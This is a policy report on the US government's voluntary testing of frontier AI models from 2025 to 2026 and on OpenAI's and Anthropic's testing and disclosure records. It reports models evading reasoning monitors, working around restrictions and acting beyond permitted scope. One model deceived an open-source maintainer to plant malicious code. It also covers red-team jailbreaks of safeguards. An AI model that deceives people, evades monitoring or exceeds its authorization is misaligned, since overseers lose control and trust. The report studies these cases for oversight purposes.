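
### A new name and a different list of risks

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. CIO Dive reported that by early summer, departures of key staff and proposed cuts to NIST's budget had raised doubts about what the agency could still do.

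Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, kept the institute. At an awards ceremony on 27 May 2025, he said that people want a place to find out whether someone has checked a model, and promised that the government would not regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week later he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long. However, FedScoop judged the body's main role to be more or less the same, which seems right for voluntary testing.

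The list of risks did change. Under its mission statement, still on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page in slightly updated wording, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NSM-25 had also included system autonomy and allowed for tests of privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. The new mission added studying foreign models, including searching them for hidden backdoors, and guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. NSM-25 remained in force for another year, so CAISI had two overlapping mandates during that time, and only NSM-25 mentioned autonomy.

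The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 strengthened CAISI's position by giving it the lead in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers. The plan also called for evaluations of Chinese models. The administration thus adopted voluntary testing as its own policy six months after ending the reporting duty.

CAISI's best-known publications since then are about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek models. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI published an evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them, and the evaluations don't show what access it had to American models. They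 do show that the center still had the staff to run substantial tests and permission to publish some of the results. Publishing a Chinese model's weaknesses also doesn't risk upsetting an American company that provides its models voluntarily.

### The agreements of May 2026

In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, which may explain the switch, but Commerce said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

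On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced access agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, and do other research with the companies. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Five companies now had agreements, up from two, but Meta still did not.

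NIST also said that developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for testing. This helps because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a test about them, even if it could answer correctly for someone who later gets past the refusals. For the earlier o1 test, the institutes had likewise received a version without all the protections planned for release. Evaluators from across the government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which NIST said had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned.

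Testing models with reduced safeguards and conducting classified tests both make access more useful to the government, but they also give companies and officials reasons to keep results secret. Publishing what a model can do without safeguards might help an attacker, and officials cannot publish classified findings.

### What the count of evaluations shows

NIST said in the same announcement that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some on unreleased advanced models.

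The count of 40 evaluations is good evidence that companies kept giving the government access after January 2025. A little over 20 months passed between the first agreements and the announcement, an average of about two evaluations a month. If companies had withdrawn access when the order was revoked, the institute would have had to finish all 40 in under five months, and it published only two from that period. The unreleased models are further evidence. Developers rarely wait more than a year to release a leading model, so CAISI had probably received those models recently.

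The number of models CAISI tested is much harder to determine because NIST did not define "evaluation". If testing one model in four subjects counts as four evaluations, 40 could mean ten models. The preceding sentence in the announcement covers tests before release, tests after release and "other research", so the total may combine all three, and it might even include the Chinese models. An evaluation could also range from an automated run lasting an afternoon to weeks of work by specialists.

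An outsider also cannot work out from the count what share of flagship releases CAISI tested without knowing which models were on the list. There is no breakdown by company. OpenAI and Anthropic probably supplied most of the American models, because they were the only developers with announced agreements for nearly the whole period, but Google or xAI could have given CAISI access to a model without announcing it.

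NIST also left out the findings, so the public cannot tell from the number whether CAISI found anything alarming, or whether a company fixed a flaw or delayed a launch as a result. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency about testing. The detailed reports of late 2024 were therefore voluntary, and a later director or Commerce Secretary could stop publishing such reports without breaking any agreement.

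### Less publication and closer White House control

Within five weeks of the announcement, CAISI's position had weakened. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, assigned classified testing of models' cyber abilities to other agencies, chiefly the NSA. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results on frontier models. He asked them to let the center keep working alongside the NSA and to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and praised the center's work on DeepSeek.

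CAISI still published at least one assessment after the Journal's report. NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released a week after the report, on 16 June. Either the instruction covered only American models or someone made an exception. Either way, the public would still learn about the weaknesses of Chinese models, while tests of American models stayed private.

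On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The center exists through decisions by Commerce Secretaries, and a law would make it harder for one of them to close it. Such a law would not by itself require any company to hand over a model.

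*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. By October the center had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Budd had written to both men. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited them to help manage the center, so White House involvement may have begun before the May agreements.

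ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, cites two unnamed former officials in describing the new reporting line as informal. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the President could bring the center more attention and money. There is no public example of an altered finding, but so little is published that outsiders would struggle to detect one.

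The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" and mentions departures but gives no headcount. If each specialist costs roughly $250,000 a year including overheads, the whole budget would pay for about 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Five of the world's richest technology developers have now agreed to let this small staff test their models. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests it does more than tolerate the testing. It may value the help, or it may prefer a friendly federal tester to stricter state laws.

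## OpenAI's testing and disclosure since the revocation

At the start of 2025, OpenAI had an access agreement in place, its o1 model had recently undergone a government test, and the company regularly published system cards. On 27 February, 38 days after President Trump revoked the order, it released GPT-4.5, its first flagship release since the revocation. In the system card published that day, OpenAI (2025) reported testing the model on biology, hacking and self-replication, three of the four subjects the order had named.

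The hacking tests used more than 100 public challenges. With 12 attempts at each, GPT-4.5 solved 53 percent of the high-school-level challenges, 16 percent of the college-level ones and 2 percent of the professional-level ones, and OpenAI rated the risk low. It rated the chemical and biological risk medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. On tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and acquire resources, GPT-4.5 scored 40 percent. OpenAI evidently did not drop these subjects as soon as the order was revoked, although it had probably prepared most of the tests before January.

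GPT-4.5 probably crossed the order's computing threshold. If it did, OpenAI would have had to send these same results to Commerce had the order still been in force. OpenAI made them public instead. There is no public evidence on whether it kept telling Commerce about its plans for future training or the protection of its model weights.

### The release record

The table covers OpenAI's main releases up to GPT-6.2 Astra. It also includes GPT-4.1, which was not a flagship release, because OpenAI published no system card for it. Where an entry is marked "Unclear", the government may still have tested the model, since OpenAI had an access agreement throughout.

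| Release | Date | Government access before release | What the testers examined and reported | System card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | None named | – | Same day |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Unclear | – | None; some safety scores in May |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Unclear | – | Same day |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | US and UK | Hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards; UK testers found the safeguards much stronger after repairs | Same day |
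| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Unclear | – | Same day, as an update to GPT-5's card |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | Unclear | – | Published, but without the Pro version |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | UK test, timing unclear | Hacking; among the strongest models tested | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK, probably before release | Behavior in simulations; some actions beyond the permitted scope | Same day |
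| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Unclear | – | No card listed in late November |

OpenAI usually published its system cards on time, but some did not cover everything in the release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2's safeguards as largely the same as those of the previous two models. This shortcut is reasonable when releases come every few months. The gap in coverage of GPT-5.4 Pro is harder to defend, because that version uses more computing power on each answer and is therefore most likely to show a dangerous ability.

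OpenAI's disclosure is most in doubt for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Late that month, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards or addenda for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Terra but none for GPT-6.2 Astra. The page may not list everything, so this is weak evidence that the model has no card.

### Shorter tests and a missing card

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testing took six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for new models.

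The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models, or training them further, on specialized material to test how much they could help with something like a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, versions saved before a model is finished.

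OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said no agreed standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 supports part of the newspaper's account. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and described its experiments as quick. Automation can speed up multiple-choice tests, but it does less to reduce the time outside experts need to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves.

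The revocation is nevertheless a poor explanation for the shorter tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before President Biden signed the order, so the model's often-cited long testing period took place without any reporting duty. The Decoder also lists o1, which came out in December 2024 while the duty was in force, among the models with no published fine-tuning results. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

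Three days after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI found it three times as likely as its predecessor to allow intentional misuse. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a card because it was not a frontier model. But in February it had published a full system card for GPT-4.5, which it also described as not a frontier model. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, it published some results on a new Safety Evaluations Hub, as eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* describes. The hub gave scores for things like refusing harmful requests, but it did not replace the tests of dangerous abilities that a card normally contains.

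OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework that week. The framework is its policy on which dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards each requires. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for persuasion, after the model persuaded another AI model to hand over money in 57 percent of simulated conversations.

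OpenAI had some grounds for the change. It had already written in the GPT-4.5 card that real influence operations depend on how people personalize, distribute and repeat messages, which a test of persuasive writing does not measure. It said it would address the problem through its usage rules and by monitoring users. Outsiders, who could read the old test results, can see very little of this monitoring.

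The revision also moved self-replication from the risks OpenAI tracks before each release to a list of areas for further research. Self-replication was one of the order's four subjects, so the revocation might explain this early cutback. But OpenAI kept biology and hacking, the order's best-known subjects, on the main list, and it removed persuasion, on which the order had never required results. OpenAI would probably have chosen differently if it had been cutting whatever the law no longer required.

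A third change allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly disclosed that it was doing so. This is consistent with the competitive pressure the testers described.

OpenAI still made some disclosures that April. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary account of how it identifies and manages risks, appeared on 15 April, the day after GPT-4.1 was released.

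### Government testing in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) describes more than a year of continuous work with CAISI and a much closer collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute.

CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 and which can operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. CAISI staff had early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they were logged in to. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

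The flaws were therefore in a product people were already using. Early access helped the testers prepare, but it did not prevent the release of a vulnerable system.

The British work began in May and concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some protections removed
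- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations
- the ability to have particular defenses switched off, so they could test the others separately

The two sides met about once a week. British testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers tried again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, enforcement and the training of the monitoring systems. By the end, the institute judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing an attack that worked against all of them now took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably notice and ban the person before the attack was finished.

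OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that CAISI had early access to that model too, and that both institutes tested its hacking, biological and chemical abilities.

The 2025 work led to specific repairs, whereas the government tests of late 2024 had no publicly known effect on the models. However, the public record became less independent, because the detailed account came from OpenAI instead of the two institutes. NIST and the AI Security Institute confirmed the work and referred readers to OpenAI's account. That account includes one success rate and an approximate count of vulnerability reports, but not the hours the government testers spent or the number of attacks they tried.

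OpenAI's September account falls short of a standard the company has since proposed. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says outside evaluations should disclose the resources available to testers and the checks they made on their results.

### The 2026 models

Governments kept testing OpenAI's models in 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the British findings on one of them. In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that models were being tested before the federal framework for testing hacking abilities was complete. Given his role, this is good evidence that OpenAI was taking part, though he named no models and gave no results.

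GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented of the 2026 releases. As it had promised before the launch, OpenAI described its testing in a system card on release day. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for hacking, the first time OpenAI had given any model its highest rating in that category. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

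The card includes several unfavorable results. When testers told it to try, Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding things from the systems that monitor its written reasoning. In one set of workplace tasks, Astra looked for a way around a warning or restriction in 19 percent of runs, down from 64 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also corrected the card publicly, with dated notes explaining changes to health scores and to the description of its alignment tests.

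Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra sometimes acted outside its permitted scope in simulations. This agrees with OpenAI's own results and suggests that the institute was still testing OpenAI's models well after the 2025 collaboration.

OpenAI made real sacrifices to reduce the risks from Astra. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to approved testers at first, paused internal work that did not meet new security rules, and paid for monitoring whenever the model uses tools. But it introduced the first of these controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident arose while OpenAI's models were attempting very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI therefore had to worry about its reputation and its regulators as well as the model.

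### What OpenAI asked of government

On 13 March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) suggested a voluntary partnership in which the government would receive information and access "in exchange for" relief from the 781 AI bills then before state legislatures. OpenAI explicitly tied testing to relief from state law, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* interpreted the proposal the same way.

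Lehane wanted Commerce to run the partnership, possibly through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get classified intelligence about threats, protection from liability, and an easier path to government contracts. They would also be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave as an example SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

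The bargain favored AI companies. Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, needs an act of Congress and is hard to undo. The access Lehane offered in return was "purely voluntary and optional", so a company could presumably have kept its exemption from state law while giving the government's testers less and less access.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* is dated 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It proposed that the most capable models should have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center could handle the work. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, undergo yearly independent audits and report serious incidents, with penalties for breaking the rules. These proposals go well beyond the old reporting duty, which required neither testing nor publication.

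CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. Once the federal system was in place, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan argues that these terms make the mandatory evaluation nearly advisory. The rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, because an unfinished test would mean automatic permission. She suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. She accepts that keeping a single government censor out of product releases is a legitimate aim, but points out that publishing a warning or suing afterwards does not undo a catastrophe.

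Her objection about timing is at least as serious. Congress can override state laws in a single vote, while CAISI would need years to develop tests, some for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. If preemption came first, California's law would stop applying before the federal replacement worked. OpenAI's wording puts the federal framework first, but Congress might not follow that order. The risk is large because CAISI's current budget is $10 million. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year.

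OpenAI asked for preemption in both proposals, but in the second it was willing to accept compulsory testing in return, rather than only optional access. In the meantime, California, New York and Illinois had advanced frontier-safety bills, and by July 2026 Lehane was praising them as the basis for a national standard. The threat of state law may not be the only reason for the change, since OpenAI's models had also become much more dangerous.

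### What the case supports about OpenAI's motives

Legal duty explains little of this record. OpenAI published tests on the order's main subjects five weeks after the revocation and gave two governments deeper access that summer. It had already begun to skimp on testing while the duty was still in force.

The evidence that OpenAI wanted expert help is stronger than one might expect from a company's public statements. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI admitted that it had used no classified information and that a full assessment of nuclear risks would need the Energy Department. CAISI later found weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that the company had missed. OpenAI may have kept CAISI's access open partly in the hope of favors from Washington, but that does not easily explain its months of work with the British institute, which had no power over American state law.

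OpenAI's pattern of publication is consistent with concern for its reputation. The company promptly published system cards for the releases that drew the most attention, and the clearest omission was for a model it first offered only to software developers. It published some of the missing test scores after people complained.

The policy proposals show that OpenAI hoped Congress would override state AI laws in return for its cooperation, but not that it would cooperate only on that condition. By July 2026, sixteen months after Lehane proposed the exchange, Congress had not overridden those laws, and OpenAI was still giving its models to government testers. It may have been cooperating in the hope of a later deal, in which case a final refusal by Congress would be a much harder test of its willingness to continue.

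## Anthropic's testing and disclosure since the revocation

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, five weeks after the revocation and three days before OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It published a system card that day reporting tests on biological weapons, hacking and autonomy, so it too kept testing the order's main subjects. The order might not have required a report to Commerce on this model anyway. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, which puts it below the order's reporting threshold.

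Anthropic also warned in the card that its next model might well need stronger protections against biological misuse. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May, it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon, so it added those protections, which use extra computing power and block some legitimate questions. No American law required this, but Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, ties safeguards to test results.

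### The release record

The table covers Anthropic's most capable models. Mythos Preview was not a flagship release, because the public could not use it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is sold to the public with extra safeguards for biology and hacking, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

| Release | Date | Government access before release | What the testers examined and reported | System card |
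|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Probably UK; US unclear | – | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | US and UK | Safeguards; weaknesses that Anthropic then worked on | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | US and UK | Safeguards, as for Opus 4 | Same day, as an addendum |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK; US unclear | Sabotage of research; none found | Same day |
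| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Probably UK; US unclear | – | Same day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected organizations only | Unnamed government bodies, probably including the UK's | Hacking and sabotage; able to carry out attacks with several stages | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Probably UK; US unclear | US: strong safeguards, by Anthropic's account. UK: unauthorized actions in hacking tests | Same day |
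| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | US, reportedly; not UK | – | Same day |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | UK, probably before release | The card has a section on UK tests | Within two days |

Anthropic published a card for every model in the table, a more complete record than OpenAI's. The evidence on government access is less complete. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes September 2026 as the first time the UK AI Security Institute had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. If that is right, the institute had early access to all the earlier models, and the remaining gaps in the evidence concern US government access.

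Anthropic gives enough detail about its private contractors' work for readers to judge how hard the testers tried. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests. The contractor found no universal jailbreak, but in four sessions it obtained a working attack by combining Fable's harmless-looking answers with help from a weaker model.

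By 2026, some of this disclosure was no longer purely voluntary. In the same card, Anthropic describes a framework for meeting its obligations under California's frontier-AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and presents its use of outside evaluators as part of that framework. The cards from early 2025 are therefore better evidence of what the company publishes when it has no legal duty to do so.

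### Work with government testers in 2025

Anthropic published an account of its work with the two government institutes on 12 September 2025, the same day OpenAI described its own. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers tests of Anthropic's classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Government testers received early versions of the classifiers, models with varying levels of protection, and internal documents, and could see the scores the classifiers gave to each attempt. The two sides were in touch daily during critical phases.

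The testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them, and one discovery led it to redesign part of the system instead of blocking a single attack. This is good evidence that the access was useful to Anthropic. But the company did not publish the number of flaws, the success rates or the hours the testers spent, so its account is even harder to check than OpenAI's.

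Anthropic's work on nuclear risks also continued after the revocation. In April 2024 it had begun a partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. The two sides then began building a classifier, in about the spring of 2025, to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

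The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that people without clearance could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, because it could not hand over users' conversations. Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons prompts, raised no false alarms and was right 96.2 percent of the time. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts concerned weapons (the 3.8 percent overall error rate divided by the 5.2 percent miss rate). Real traffic contains almost no such conversations, so the absence of false alarms in the test is weak evidence of how the classifier performs in everyday use. After it entered service, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East.

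This partnership is the clearest case of a company seeking expertise it could not get elsewhere. Much of the agency's knowledge about weapons is classified, and no private contractor could have supplied the list.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and declined to put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's hacking ability. Mythos could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write working attacks on them, without human guidance.

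The older tests had become too easy for the model. Anthropic ran it on 35 public hacking challenges, ten times each, and it solved every challenge on every attempt. Less than 18 months earlier, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 13 of 40 such challenges.

A harder test used real flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since fixed. Testers gave Mythos 50 categories of crash and asked it to turn one into an attack that ran code of its choosing. In earlier work, Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded very reliably, mostly by using the same two flaws, and still beat the older models when the testers removed those flaws. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so an attack that succeeded there would not necessarily have worked against an ordinary user.

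Outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, ran Mythos on simulated computer networks that had no active defenders. It was the first model to complete a corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a network of industrial control equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute as confirming that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks.

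Anthropic called Mythos its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as intended, but also the one likely to pose the greatest risk from misaligned behavior. It compared Mythos to a skilled mountain guide, who may lead clients into more danger than a careless novice would because the guide takes them on harder routes. The good test results should also be discounted somewhat. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Government evaluators face the same problem.

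Anthropic gave Mythos to outside groups, including "government organizations", to test for hacking, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company also briefed American and British officials around the time of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The American agencies briefed reportedly included CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It is unclear when officials first learned what the model could do. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Their use followed a 24-hour internal review, which the company had not held for any earlier model.

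A reporting duty might have made the most difference here. Mythos was probably above the order's threshold, though this has not been publicly confirmed. If it was, Commerce's proposed rule would have required Anthropic to give notice of the training before the model existed, whereas with voluntary briefings the company chooses when to tell the government.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos to organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. No American law required Anthropic to hold the model back, and the old reporting duty would not have done so either. Anthropic stated in the card that the decision did not result from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

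Anthropic held back a model that many customers would have paid for, which suggests real concern about risk. CMS notes that sceptics will see a publicity stunt, and the announcement did draw attention to Anthropic's products. The sacrifice was also fairly short, since Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks later, with safeguards that passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, called this approach "deliberately more conservative" and accepted that it would catch some legitimate work, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But publicity is a poor explanation for the whole episode, because the British institute's findings confirm that the danger was real.

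### Testing during the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic prepared Mythos for release during a serious dispute with the U.S. government. The company held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to force the company to comply by using the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110.

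On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department formally labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked part of the government's action later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label while it considered a second case.

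Anthropic almost certainly kept working with CAISI through this period, though the evidence for March and April is indirect. If any American agency was among the "government organizations" that tested Mythos, it probably did so after the President's instruction, because Anthropic's own staff gained general use of the model only three days before that instruction. On 5 May, two months after the label, NIST announced that CAISI had renegotiated its access agreement with Anthropic, which suggests that neither side meant to abandon it.

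The evidence from the summer is firmer. After the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and, Anthropic reported, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic needed the restrictions lifted, so the test shows less about what it would do voluntarily.

Anthropic continued to share models after the events of February and March, when it had lost the government's favor and was suing it. This fits more easily with its need for expert help, which the dispute did not change, than with a wish to stay in favor. Continued testing doesn't rule out a wish for goodwill, though, because CAISI belongs to Commerce, and a company under attack from one department has more reason to be useful to another. The refusal is better evidence, because Anthropic gave up a large contract and risked its standing with every military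 supplier over two restrictions, so it was clearly not doing whatever the administration wanted.

### Britain loses and regains access

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK AI Security Institute test it first. Anthropic did give access to similar American organizations, according to the Financial Times (cited in Kelly, 2026). Later that month, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that the institute would also miss pre-release testing of another new Anthropic model and one from OpenAI.

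*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) gives background that may help explain the change. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but a person rejected the code. The institute had turned off Anthropic's hacking safeguards and allowed internet access for the test, so ordinary customers would not have used the model under the same conditions.

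Anthropic accepted that security controls and the model's behavior had both contributed, and it paused some external hacking evaluations. The pause might explain the missing test of Mythos 5.1, but it does not easily explain why American testers kept their access. Ticong points out that British testers had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected American organizations. Pressure from Washington is another possible explanation. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic.

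The break appears to have been short. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November system card, lists a section on testing by the British institute in its contents. Still, a tester that needs the company's consent can lose access just after reporting something serious, whatever the company's reason.

### The pause pledge and METR's reviews

Anthropic also weakened a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued.

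The argument has some merit, since a pause by one company might let a less careful one take the lead. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic adopted the pledge, and a promise that lapses under competition is weakest when people most need it. Anthropic replaced this limit on its conduct with a commitment to explain itself by publishing regular risk reports and updating them when it released a significantly more capable model. The value of that commitment depends on how accurate the reports are.

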